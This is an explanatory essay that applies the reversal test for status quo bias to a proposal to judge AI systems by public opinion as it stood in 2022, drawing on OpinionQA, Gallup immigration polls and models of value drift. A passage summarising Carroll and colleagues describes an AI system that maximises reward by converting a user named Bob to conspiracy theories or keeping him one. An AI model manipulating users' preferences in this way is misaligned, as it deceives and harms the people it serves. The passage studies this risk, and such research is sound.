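# The reversal test and status quo bias in proposals to freeze public values

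## The proposal to judge AI by public opinion as it stood in 2022

Many people now ask AI systems about politics, religion and private conduct, and some observers worry that the answers are changing public opinion. A natural response is to judge AI systems by public opinion as it stood in 2022, before the chatbot ChatGPT had time to affect it, and to keep that standard even if opinion later changes. Status quo bias is the error of judging an option better because it is the existing state of affairs. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test, a method for detecting that error. Under the test, anyone who thinks that a change in one direction would be bad must say whether the opposite change would also be bad and, if so, why the present setting is the best one. The test suits disputes like this one, in which one side wants to keep some quantity where it is.

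### What a values benchmark is

In computing, a benchmark is a set of tasks used to score and compare systems. Developers can check arithmetic against an answer key, but people disagree about the right answers on abortion or gun control, so checking how an AI system handles such questions requires something else. A values benchmark is the record of human values used to judge an AI's conduct on contested questions. It might consist of opinion polls, or of principles that members of the public helped to write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used such principles. The researchers trained one model on a "constitution" (a written list of principles for the model's behaviour) drawn from public input, and another on the constitution that the company Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The model trained on the public's principles scored better on a test of social bias and equally well on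 tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Polls are the more exact kind of record. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the same questions to nine language models and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the distribution of human answers.

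Their measure takes account of how far apart two answers lie. It numbers the N possible answers in order and finds the least shifting that would turn one spread into the other, a quantity W known as the Wasserstein distance. Agreement on a question is then

1 − W / (N − 1),

and the overall score is the average across questions. Take four answers running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and suppose every human respondent picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while a model that always picks the last scores 0. On most topics the models agreed with the US public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models that developers had further trained on human feedback tended to represent the public less well than models without that training.

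### The circle

People who judge an AI system by public opinion assume that the opinion is independent of the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this assumption fails. Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, treats preferences as fixed targets outside the system. But people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, which now include AI systems.

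Suppose half the public agrees with some statement, and a popular chatbot leans towards it 70 per cent of the time, a gap of 20 points. Over the next year people discuss the statement with the chatbot, and public agreement rises to 60 per cent, which narrows the gap to 10 points. By the benchmark, the chatbot has become much more representative without anyone altering it. Tracking, which means updating the benchmark as public opinion changes, therefore counts AI influence in an AI system's favour. AI influence here means changes in what people value that would not have happened without AI systems.

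A standard that follows public opinion causes more trouble when an AI system can gain by changing that opinion. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. The usual model of a learning system has one reward function, a rule that scores each action. In the paper's model, the person's reward function can change over time, and the system's actions can change it. In a toy example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now scores such exposure at −100, but would score it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises whatever score Bob gives at each moment takes the penalty once and collects the gain at every later step, so over any run longer than two steps its best policy is to convert him. The scores are stipulated, so the example cannot show how often real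 systems face such an incentive, but it does show that a standard which follows a person's views can reward changing them.

The proposal uses public opinion from 2022 to avoid judging AI by views that AI has influenced. By September 2023, Santurkar and colleagues were reporting, in a brief for policymakers, a concern that AI-generated text might sway people's political beliefs without their noticing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so conversations with it cannot have shaped a poll that closed before then. Other AI systems may have, since algorithms had long been choosing what people saw online. Such a poll provides a snapshot, meaning a values benchmark taken from opinion at one date.

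### Freezing the benchmark, freezing people, slowing the updates

The proposal would keep public opinion as it stood in 2022 as the benchmark for AI, however people's views change later. Two other policies are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, a government or company might try to freeze opinion itself. This would be a form of lock-in, a state in which a set of values is kept in place so firmly that later changes of mind have no effect, and someone who fears AI influence on opinion has no reason to want it. In the second, a developer might update the benchmark slowly, so that it lags behind opinion but eventually catches up.

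A model by three Google DeepMind researchers helps to tell these policies apart, because it treats people's values and the AI system's record of them as separate quantities. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, write V for the values a person holds, M for the AI system's record of them, and λ for the rate at which the record updates:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t).

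At λ = 1 the record copies the person's latest values at every step. A smaller λ slows the updates, and λ = 0 freezes the record. Suppose changing circumstances shift the person's values at a steady speed v. If λ is above 0, the record eventually trails those values by a constant distance v/λ, which is ten steps' worth of change at λ = 0.1 and a hundred at λ = 0.01. Slowing the updates therefore keeps the error bounded, whereas freezing the record lets it grow for as long as circumstances keep changing.

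The model also includes a term for how strongly an AI system pulls its user towards the record. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a population of people, each with a personal assistant, and then abruptly changed the values best suited to their circumstances. Recovery took far longer where the pull was strong and the record updated slowly. A persuasive AI that keeps to an old record can therefore slow changes in people's values, so freezing the benchmark might partly freeze opinion too. The result calls for some caution because the simulation contains no survey data and concerns personal assistants rather than one public standard. It also assumes that some set of values fits the circumstances best, so lagging behind automatically counts as a loss.

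### The nearest published proposals

No author or organisation appears to have proposed 2022 as the date. The closest reasoned discussion comes from the online debate about value learning, the idea that a very capable AI should work out what humans value and act on it. One contributor saw that such a system could change the values it was meant to learn, and likened this to steering by a magnetic compass in a vehicle with a strong magnetic field of its own. The writer considered several remedies, including using human values as they stood shortly before the arrival of artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. That date would probably fall in the late 2020s.

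The proposal's appeal is practical, because the internet holds a vast number of documents from the recent past. An alternative standard is what people would value today if AI were not affecting them, but those people do not exist and cannot be surveyed. That standard also depends on why the imagined world lacks AI, because a humanity that had banned AI would be unusually cautious.

The same writer made two objections. First, new technology will raise questions that people of the chosen date had hardly considered, such as how far to alter human genes or whether to merge minds with machines. Their views on these would be naive and would give less and less guidance over time. Second, a permanent standard privileges one generation, which includes many people without a good education and has prejudices that its descendants may well find shameful. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would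 make the choice less parochial, but would give far more weight to views from before modern science. In the end, the writer tentatively preferred a looser anchor in evolved human nature.

Carroll and colleagues examined a formal rule similar to freezing, in which a system scores every action by the preferences a person had at the outset. The hope is that such a system would gain nothing by changing the person. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first records his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to win him back if he stops believing. Freezing preferences at a given date also preserves the mistakes people held then. They compared eight such rules, including one based on how preferences would have developed without the AI, and found that each either risked unwelcome influence or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

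Benchmarks built from surveys also fix a date for public opinion, without a stated reason for choosing it. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew polls selected to cover a range of topics. Their paper appeared in March 2023, so the answers describe opinion from before ChatGPT or from its first few months. A developer who scores a new model on OpinionQA today compares it with those answers, and so uses something close to a frozen benchmark without having decided to. The researchers did not intend this use. They described the dataset as a probe, warned developers against indiscriminately optimising for it, and said in their policy brief that they had not explored whether, or when, models ought to match human opinion.

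Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSurvey*, tested how well language models can reproduce each stage of a social survey. To train their own models they gathered 411,174 survey records from four sources:

| Survey | Edition used | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Social Survey | 2021 | latest data |
| Chinese General Social Survey | 2023 | most recent wave |
| European Social Survey | Round 11 | most recent public round |
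| Pew's American Trends Panel | waves 40, 41, 54, 81 and 103 | relevance of topics |

One of the two Chinese surveys was conducted before ChatGPT's release and the other after it. Anyone who takes the case for 2022 seriously would see this as a flaw in the collection, because it mixes opinion from before and after chatbots. The mix was not a problem for Lin and colleagues, who wanted recent and relevant data.

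### The case for freezing

Nobody seems to have argued for 2022 in print, so the following is a reconstruction of the strongest case for it and should not be credited to any author.

1. **AI systems need a standard on contested questions, and the public should supply it.** Any reply to such a question favours some view, and Santurkar and colleagues count even a refusal as expressing one. If somebody's values must serve as the standard, those of the public have a better claim than those of a few companies.
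2. **A standard must be independent of what it judges.** *What are human values* (2024), a paper on how to choose a target for alignment, includes resistance to influence by third parties among its six criteria for a good one. The firms that build chatbots are surely among the parties whose influence such a target should resist.
3. **Opinion since ChatGPT contains an unknown amount of AI influence, and nobody can subtract it.** A poll taken in 2026 gives one set of figures. There is no second public, identical except for having gone without AI, with which to compare them.
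4. **Opinion in 2022 is the most recent opinion free of that influence.** An older snapshot would be just as independent but would suffer more from staleness, the loss of authority or fit that comes with age. A newer one would be fresher and no longer independent.
5. **The errors of a frozen benchmark are easier to see and to put right.** If the public has a genuine change of heart, anyone can lay a new poll beside the old one and notice the difference, and voters and legislators can act on their new views in the meantime. If a tracking benchmark has absorbed AI influence, the figures look perfectly normal.

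AI systems should therefore answer to the public opinion of 2022, whatever the public comes to think later.

Some critics would reject the first premise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should not aim at the preferences of any individual or of humanity as a whole. They say a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This is a serious alternative, but it counts as much against tracking public opinion as against freezing it, because both judge AI by a record of what people prefer. It therefore doesn't help decide which year's opinion to use.

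Only the fourth premise picks out a year. A snapshot from 2012 would equally satisfy the need for a public standard, the demand for independence and the impossibility of subtracting AI influence. The advantage of 2022 over 2012 is that it is more recent, but 2026 is more recent still. The argument therefore works only if independence matters enough to rule out 2026 and recency matters enough to rule out 2012. There may be reasons to weigh them that way. It is also possible that 2022 appeals because people remember it as the world just before the change, and that people used to different opinions would have found a different date equally obvious.

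## How the reversal test works

It is hard to prove that people are biased toward what they are used to, because they can reply that their critics are too fond of novelty. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) addressed this problem in the debate over human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities. They imagined a medically safe and affordable way to increase intelligence, such as genetic engineering, and asked whether its long-term consequences would be good overall. Opponents feared that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons, and that inequality would widen if only some people had access. Supporters suspected a bias against the new. Bostrom and Ord granted that opponents could accuse supporters of bias too, and looked for a way to decide between the two sides.

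### Status quo bias as an error

Nobody can calculate what a more intelligent population would do over several generations, or how good the result would be. Bostrom and Ord point out that people face the same two uncertainties when they decide whether to marry or to back a major social reform. People have to make such decisions partly by intuition, so removing a strong bias from their intuitions can help more than giving them more facts.

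Psychologists tend to describe status quo bias as a pattern of choice. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* defines it as a tendency to prefer the current state of affairs even if a change would bring better expected outcomes. Its historical example is coffee, which some countries once banned as an unacceptable drug and which people later came to accept. Status quo bias could explain this shift, but so could people learning from experience that coffee did little harm.

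Bostrom and Ord need the narrower sense of status quo bias, in which it is an error, because they want to show that some moral judgments are mistaken. In this sense, people show the bias only when they wrongly judge an option to be better because it is the status quo. Someone who prefers the existing arrangement for good reasons does not have the bias, and neither does someone who prefers it because of an arithmetic mistake.

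The definition also excludes mere liking. A man who turns down a better mug because he has grown fond of his old one has made no error. In ethics, fondness is not a defence, because the person judging a policy is supposed to work out whether it is good, not just report a preference. Other people's attachments still count, because a change could hurt those people, but a judge who likes the status quo may overestimate how much they would suffer. Similarly, someone who misses the public mood of 2022 has made no mistake, but it would be a mistake to judge that year's opinion a better standard for AI because it is familiar.

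### The steps of the test

The test applies to any quantity that someone could in principle move up or down. With intelligence as the example, it runs as follows.

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence, by a safe method, would have bad consequences overall.
2. The tester asks the same person whether *lowering* intelligence, by an equally safe method, would have good consequences.
3. If the answer is yes, the person's view is consistent. They think people are too intelligent already, and they can go on to argue for that.
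4. If the answer is no, the person is committed to the view that the present level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and just below it. They now have to explain why.
5. If they have no adequate explanation, others have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Hardly anyone would welcome a safe way of making people less intelligent, so most opponents of enhancement reach the fourth step. Some may then change their minds and decide that a little more intelligence would be good. Bostrom and Ord infer that their earlier judgment was biased. This does not quite follow, because a question about lowering intelligence can also remind people of benefits they had overlooked, and overlooking a benefit is not the same as favouring the status quo.

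The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, came close to applying the test to its own views in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council wrote that very long lives might lose some of their worth, and wondered whether medicine had already extended life too far. It then said that it did not want shorter lives, and that it did not consider the present average lifespan ideal either. Bostrom and Ord object that the council did not pursue the question further. If it thought that longer and shorter maximum lifespans would both be worse than the present one, it should have explained why. It could consistently reject both changes while denying that the present lifespan is ideal only if something else, such as the disruption or risk of changing, counted against moving in either direction.

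### Why few settings are the best ones

A local optimum is a setting from which any small change, in either direction, makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord picture the goodness of a society's situation as a curve that rises and falls as some quantity, such as intelligence, increases. Such a curve usually has only a few peaks, and at almost every other point a small step in one direction would be an improvement. So it would be surprising if the actual level of intelligence were at a peak, and anyone who believes that it is should give a reason.

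A simple case shows how surprising it would be for a small change in either direction to make things worse. Suppose a quantity can take any value from 0 to 100, the best value is 70, and things get worse at the same rate on both sides of it. A society at 60 gains by moving up one point, and a society at 80 gains by moving down one point. Both moves would make things worse only for a society within half a point of 70, which is 1 per cent of the range. If nothing has steered the quantity towards its best value, the chance that it falls within that 1 per cent is about 1 in 100.

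The same case shows why the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes, a limit Bostrom and Ord mention in a note. A jump of 20 points in either direction leaves any society less than 10 points from the best setting worse off, and that band covers 20 per cent of the range. Someone who rejects drastic changes in both directions is therefore claiming much less about how close society is to the best setting than someone who rejects small ones.

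The calculation assumes that nothing has steered the quantity. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2015) defend a modest version of this assumption for the biological states behind human abilities. Evolution, environment and social pressure set the usual level of these states, largely independently of what people value. That level may well serve some useful function, so it is not random, but it is unlikely to be the best one by our own values. Kahane and Savulescu conclude that we have some initial reason either to raise or to lower it. The inference is weaker for public opinion, because people form it partly by arguing about what is right.

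The phrase "either to raise or to lower" matters because the reasoning about peaks makes it likely that some small change would be an improvement, but doesn't indicate which. With intelligence the direction seems obvious, because almost everyone agrees that less would be worse. Where people disagree about the direction, someone can fail the test and still not know whether an increase or a decrease would be better.

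### When the status quo survives

Bostrom and Ord allow that a preference for the status quo may be justified, and they set out four arguments that an opponent of change might give. The argument from evolutionary adaptation is that natural selection has already brought the trait to its best level. The argument from transition costs is that a better setting may not be worth the trouble of reaching it, as may be true of switching the United States to metric units. The argument from risk is that the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. The argument from person-affecting ethics is that we should count only benefits to people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, and that bringing cleverer people into the world benefits none of them.

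Bostrom and Ord think that all four arguments fail for intelligence but that some succeed for other traits. The evolutionary argument works for the size of the human heart relative to the body, for example. Natural selection would have weeded out badly proportioned hearts, so anyone who says that the average heart is too large or too small has to explain why. The argument holds only if the trait does the same job now as it did for our distant ancestors, with the same trade-offs, and evolution has had time to find the best value. What helped people reproduce must also be what makes their lives go well. A sweet tooth doesn't meet these conditions, because it was useful when sugar was scarce but is harmful where chocolate bars are always within reach.

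Average height passes the test for a different reason. If a treatment made everyone four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit to make up for this. Bostrom and Ord accept that people might have reason to prevent a drift in either direction, though they add that the example is unrealistic because real gains in height have come with better nutrition. The argument from poor fit does not show that the present height is better than any other, because a population that had always been four inches taller would have clothes, buildings and vehicles that fit, and an equally good reason to stay that height.

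The third case concerns equality. Suppose that only the rich could afford to enhance their intelligence, and someone objects that this is unfair. Bostrom and Ord ask whether slight brain damage to the rich would then be an improvement. Anyone who says no has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is just right. In a note, they admit that this reasoning fails for people in the middle. Take three people with welfare levels of 5, 10 and 15, and measure inequality by adding up the squared distances from the average, which gives 50. Moving the richest person up a point raises the total to about 60.7, and moving them down a point lowers it to about 40.7. Moving the middle person a point in either direction raises it to about 50.7, so that person is already at a local optimum for equality.

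The middle is best here because of how the measure is defined, not by coincidence. The same is true of any measure that scores things by how close they are to a reference point. Anyone who judges an AI system by how closely it agrees with the public of 2022 has made 2022 the best year by definition, and still needs a reason for choosing that year.

Some people who oppose a change do not have to defend the status quo, because they would favor a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues against genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should remain "open to the unbidden", meaning that they should accept children as they come. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to how much control parents have over what their children are like. Those who think more control would be bad should say whether less would be good. Sandel seems to think it would, since he objects to some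 of the influence parents already exert. He is therefore not claiming that today's level is best, and Bostrom and Ord say his view may pass the test. He could still be wrong about parental control, but status quo bias would be a poor explanation of his error.

The test also covers only consequences. It cannot answer the objection that altering embryos wrongs the people they become, however well their lives turn out. Bostrom and Ord say only that it can check any claims about consequences that the objection relies on. The test does not detect "progress bias", an undue preference for the new. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, proposes a matching test for that bias and treats status quo bias as one of several influences on attitudes to new technology. Applying the reversal test to defenders of 2022 therefore does not show that tracking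 is free of bias.

### Nordmann's objections

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to a style of argument in which ethicists describe a remote technological possibility and then discuss it as though it were about to happen. Some of his complaint does not apply here, because many people already use chatbots. But he also makes three objections to the reversal test itself.

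He argues that the test offers a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. This overlooks the other answers that Bostrom and Ord allow. Someone can oppose making people taller because existing doorways would be too low, or oppose more parental control because there is already too much, without believing that human nature is ideal.

His next objection is that the test reverses the proper burden of proof. Those who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real, whereas Bostrom and Ord, he says, demand a justification from people who decline to prepare for an unknown future. He compares this to creationists who want equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot prove evolution beyond all doubt. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*,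 replies that the comparison fails because creationists are trying to escape a large body of evidence, and there is no comparable body of evidence that opposing enhancement is right. A further reply is that the burden falls only on someone who claims both that more would be worse and that less would be worse. A person who has no opinion about enhancement, or who thinks other problems deserve attention first, has made neither claim and owes no explanation.

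Nordmann's third and deeper objection is that a human being is not a collection of parameters that someone could improve one at a time. Engineers can ask whether a product could be lighter or faster, but he thinks we have no standpoint from which to say what a better humanity would be. He wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start fighting one another.

There is a real difficulty here, and a small model brings it out. Suppose that two traits, x and y, work well only in step, and that the goodness of the outcome is

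x + y − 3|x − y|.

With both traits at 10, the outcome is worth 20. Raising only one of them, x, to 11 gives 18, and lowering it to 9 gives 16. Someone who rejects both changes to x is right, even though raising both traits together gives 22. To a tester who looks only at x, this person appears to be defending a suspicious coincidence.

The reversal test allows for cases where the best value of one quantity depends on something else, because a person can meet the burden of proof by pointing to that dependence. Height is an example, since buildings and clothes are made to fit people's current heights. Anyone who uses the test should consider what else would have to change along with the quantity in question. This applies to opinion polls too. Santurkar and colleagues' score treats each question separately, although people's views on abortion, religion and the family are related.

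### Clarke and Weidemann on the method

Clarke is more sympathetic. He notes that many philosophers have used the test to accuse others of status quo bias, and argues that they should repair it first. He thinks the test should be described differently, that its burden of proof needs clarifying, and that it is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose. He also thinks they missed one way of meeting the burden.

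The wording matters partly because "status quo bias" has more than one meaning. Clarke observes that when Jacob Nebel calls the reversal test a test for *irrational* status quo bias, he is redescribing what Bostrom and Ord proposed. The adjective is useful, since the psychologists' definition also covers people who keep what they have simply because they are fond of it. A second problem is that the formal statement of the test requires the objector to explain why our position "cannot be improved" by changing the quantity. Yet an American who opposes the metric system because of the cost of switching may agree that metric units are better. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a legitimate reply, so their formal statement is stricter than they intend. The objector should only have to explain why neither increasing nor decreasing the quantity is worthwhile.

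Bostrom and Ord are also unclear about how good the explanation must be. In different places they ask for "some good reason", a "sufficient reason", a "convincing argument" and a "strong justification", which are not the same standard. Their reasoning about peaks suggests that the explanation should be stronger the less likely the coincidence is. In the example with values from 0 to 100, the odds against being near enough to the best value are 99 to 1 for steps of one point and 4 to 1 for steps of 20 points. Someone who claims that society would lose by moving a single point either way therefore needs much stronger evidence than someone who objects only to large jumps.

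Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is more useful in some cases than in others, and that it applies to changes in a continuous quantity, one that can take any value along a scale. Some disputes involve no such quantity. A choice between two constitutions, for example, has no obvious "opposite direction". This limit does not weaken the test where it does apply. But before claiming that a freeze at 2022 values fails the test, a critic has to name the quantity that would change, say what moving it the other way would involve, and consider steps small enough for the reasoning about peaks to hold.

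Christian Weidemann, in a 2009 chapter on the burden of proof that Clarke cites, criticizes the double reversal test, the two-step version in which one asks whether to undo a change once the reason for making it has gone. Bostrom and Ord designed this version so that one overall judgment would cover transition costs along with everything else. Weidemann grants that it is sometimes useful but worries that it can obscure the practical question, which may be precisely how large those costs are and whether the benefits outweigh them. Bostrom and Ord include transition costs in the overall judgment because estimates of them also rest on intuition, and a person who dislikes a change can easily imagine heavy costs. But a single overall judgment doesn't help someone who has to plan and pay for the change. It is sensible to make the overall judgment, list the costs one by one, and look again at both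 if they disagree.

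## What is being reversed, and by whose values the result is judged

Anyone who applies the reversal test to the freeze must first settle which quantity would change, which level of it counts as the existing one, and whose values decide whether the result is better. These questions were easy to answer for intelligence, but all three are hard for a frozen values benchmark, and the verdict depends on the answers.

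### One survey question, 2012 to 2026

Gallup's polling on immigration makes the choices clearer. Gallup first asked Americans in 1965 whether they wanted immigration to stay at its present level, increase or decrease, and it has asked at least once a year since 1999. Its *June Wave 1* (2026) gives the whole series. These are the percentages for 2012 and every year since 2022.

| Poll | Present level | Increased | Decreased | No opinion |
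|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 | 21 | 35 | 3 |
| July 2022 | 31 | 27 | 38 | 4 |
| June 2023 | 31 | 26 | 41 | 1 |
| June 2024 | 25 | 16 | 55 | 4 |
| June 2025 | 38 | 26 | 30 | 6 |
| June 2026 | 35 | 31 | 29 | 5 |

The proposal would keep the figures from July 2022, which Gallup collected four months before ChatGPT appeared. The share of respondents who wanted less immigration then rose by 17 points in two years and fell by 26 in the next two. An AI system that still used the 2022 figures would have understated that share in 2024 and would overstate it today. Gallup puts the margin of error for the 2026 poll at plus or minus 4 points. If the older polls were about as precise, the three-point difference between 2012 and 2022 could be due to chance, but the later swings are too large for that.

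Republicans account for the sharpest of these swings. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports that 88 per cent of them wanted less immigration in 2024 and 48 per cent in 2026. The pollsters conjecture that this happened because illegal immigration had fallen, a new president had taken office, and some Republicans felt that the government was dealing with the problem. "Present level" means whatever level the country has on the day of the interview, so someone who wanted less immigration in 2022, and got it, may now choose "present level" without any change in values. Answers to a broader question changed much less. The share who called immigration a good thing for the country was 70 per cent in 2022, 64 in 2024 and 73 in 2026.

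So the answers people gave in 2022 can stop matching the values behind them. An AI system that still put the "decreased" share at 38 per cent would be reporting what people thought of a level of immigration that may no longer exist. A defender of freezing could keep the underlying values instead, but somebody would then have to interpret the answers to identify those values, and polls were attractive partly because they seemed to make interpretation unnecessary.

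Whoever picks a snapshot of public opinion picks the wording of the question as well as the year. Stanford's *Legal Immigration* reports a September 2025 survey that asked only about legal immigration and found that 23 per cent wanted less of it. Three months earlier, Gallup found that 30 per cent wanted less immigration in general. That seven-point gap is nearly as large as the nine-point difference between 2022 and 2026 in Gallup's series.

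### Date, level and speed

The freeze sets a position on at least three scales: the date of the snapshot, the level of support it records for some view, and how fast the record changes.

The date of the snapshot does not suit the reversal test well, though it looks like the natural choice because the dispute is about 2022. One can ask whether moving the snapshot back to 2012 or forward to 2026 would be an improvement, but the test's reasoning about peaks assumes that a small step makes a small difference, and a small change of date can make a large one. In June 2001, 41 per cent of Americans wanted less immigration. In October, after the attacks of 11 September, 58 per cent did. That four-month change was as large as the change from 2022 to 2024.

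On a scale this jagged, a local optimum is unremarkable. If the quality of snapshots varied randomly from year to year, about one year in three would beat both its neighbours. The claim that 2022 makes a better benchmark than 2021 or 2023 is therefore not very surprising. The claim that it beats every year since Gallup first asked the question is more surprising, because there are 62 of them. In either case, the defender has a reason to expect a peak at 2022, since later opinion contains AI influence and earlier opinion is more out of date. How good that reason is depends on facts about AI, which the reversal test cannot establish.

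The test works much better on the level of support for a single view. The share of Americans who want less immigration can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and it has moved both ways since 2022. Someone might object to a benchmark that followed the public down from 38 per cent to 29. Would they also have objected when it followed the public up to 55? If they minded the fall and welcomed the rise, they disagree with what Americans now think about immigration, and they should argue about immigration. If they minded both, they seem to need to explain why 38 is the right figure, and it is hard to imagine how they could.

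Even here "the opposite direction" needs careful definition, because the question has three answers, and a tester who follows only the "decreased" share misses how people divide between the other two. Between 2022 and 2024 the "decreased" share gained 17 points, 11 from "increased" and 6 from "present level". The exact reverse, starting from 2022, would be a public in which 38 per cent wanted more immigration and 21 per cent wanted less. No such public appears in the series, where the "increased" share has never passed 34 per cent.

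The defender can also reasonably reply that they minded both movements because the benchmark moved, and that they would have kept 29 or 55 just as readily if that had been the figure in July 2022. This reply doesn't depend on 38 being best. The test is a good objection to people who think the public of 2022 had the right opinions, but not to people who only want a fixed standard.

Those people care about the speed of updating, the rate λ in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. A freeze sets this rate to zero. A negative rate would make no sense, since it would push the record away from people's views, so we can't ask whether updating slightly more slowly than a freeze would be worse. The reasoning about peaks is also weak here, because a setting in the middle of a scale is a local optimum only if things get worse on both sides, while a setting at the end needs them to get worse on only one.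 Zero is often the right amount, as it is for lead in drinking water.

One could instead apply the reversal test to the speed at which developers now revise their benchmarks, and ask whether slower or faster would be better. Defenders of freezing will say that slower is better and faster is worse. That is the same kind of consistent view as Sandel's on parental control, and it passes the test.

But it passes rather too easily. If slower were always better, the ideal record would have stopped in 1965 or earlier. The defender wants the record to follow opinion up to 2022 and ignore it afterwards, which is a switch from λ = 1 to λ = 0 on a particular day. A preference for slower change doesn't explain why the switch should come then, so the defender must again find a reason in the date itself.

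Very slow updating is worth considering before choosing a freeze. Suppose a developer starts with 38 per cent in 2022 and, after each yearly poll, moves the record a tenth of the way towards the new figure. The record would be 38.3 in 2023, 40.0 in 2024, 39.0 in 2025 and 38.0 in 2026, the same as a frozen record. If the developer moved it halfway each time, it would be 39.5, 47.3, 38.6 and 33.8. In 2025 the frozen record was slightly closer to public opinion than the one that moved halfway. When opinion swings out and back, a freeze does little harm and slow updating gives a similar result. The two diverge only when opinion drifts steadily in one direction.

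### Which status quo a freeze would keep

In 2026 the opinions of 2022 are no longer the status quo, so it is not obvious that people who want to keep them can be guilty of status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean the current value of a quantity or the state that will result if nobody intervenes. The freeze adds a third candidate, an earlier value. On the immigration question, the earlier value is the 38 per cent of July 2022 and the current value is the 29 per cent of June 2026. The default is that opinion keeps changing and the record changes with it. A freeze keeps the 2022 figure as the benchmark instead of the 2026 one, and the benchmark stops following opinion, though people remain free to change their minds.

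Somebody who made the same proposal in December 2022 would have been asking to keep things as they were, but each year the proposal becomes more of a restoration. In the passage on lifespan that Bostrom and Ord criticise, the President's Council on Bioethics denied that "the present (or any specific time past)" was ideal. A defender of freezing has to make a case for a specific time past, at least as a standard for machines.

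"Status quo bias" can describe people on both sides of this dispute. A developer who still scores models on OpinionQA because it is already in use favours an existing arrangement, even though the opinions in the dataset are old. Someone who prefers tracking only because standards have always changed over time also favours the default because it is the default. A person who looks back to 2022 from 2026 is better described as attached to a remembered state.

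The reasoning behind the test also applies to a past value, which is just as unlikely to be a peak if somebody picked it for reasons unconnected with its merit. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 because a company was ready to release it, which has no bearing on whether Americans were thinking well about immigration that year. So if a defender claims that the opinions of 2022 were better than those before and since, the coincidence is as suspicious as any in the original paper. If the claim is only that they were the last opinions formed without chatbots, the release date is relevant and there is no coincidence to explain.

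### Every year's values put that year first

Suppose the defender does make the bolder claim, that 2022 had the better opinions. The difficulty is then to find a judge.

1. Nobody can call one year's opinions a better standard than another's without using some values to judge them.
2. Anyone who judges by the values of 2022 will put the opinions of 2022 first.
3. Anyone who judges by the values of 1950 will put the opinions of 1950 first, and the same holds for every other year.
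4. Coming first by its own values is therefore something that every year manages, and it is no reason to choose one of them.
5. A defender of 2022 needs other values to judge by, or a reason that does not involve ranking opinions at all.

The table shows the pattern using the measure of agreement that Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA. It leaves out people with no opinion and orders the answers to Gallup's question from more immigration to less. Each row uses one year as the benchmark, and each column gives the score of an AI system that perfectly matched the public in that column's year.

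| Benchmark | 2012 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2022 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 2024 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2026 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on the diagonal follow from the arithmetic, so only the other scores are informative, and only slightly. One could rank each year by its average score under the other years' values, leaving out its score under its own. 2012 and 2022 then tie with an average of 0.91, and 2024 comes last. But this method favours years that are typical of those in the table, and a typical opinion need not be a good one. For example, adding 1995, when 65 per cent wanted less immigration, would improve the standing of 2024.

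The second step of the argument is the weakest, because people do not always put their own values first. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about how to decide when one's own values may change, describes a man named Giang who values seriousness but would like to be a little less serious. He considers spending more time with a friend whose balance he admires. A whole public could be in his position. Many people in 2022 may have hoped that their grandchildren would be wiser than they were, and would have been alarmed to hear that their own answers would bind machines permanently. This gap in the argument does not help the defender, because if people in 2022 did not put their own values first, those values count against the freeze.

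### Judging by the values people hold now

Today's public is the obvious alternative judge. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that when our aims rest on judgments of value, it is rational to give priority to the judgments we now accept. A person can sensibly say, "This is true, but I used not to believe it," but not, "This is true, but I do not now believe it." Someone who once wanted something because of an ideal they have since rejected can ignore the old desire. By this reasoning, people who have reconsidered immigration since 2022 have no reason to defer to what they said then.

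Parfit allows an exception for cases where we regard a change in our own values as a corruption. His example is poets, many of whom choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. Someone who believes that their judgment has declined should give more weight to what they used to think. Defenders of 2022 values will say that AI influence is this kind of decline.

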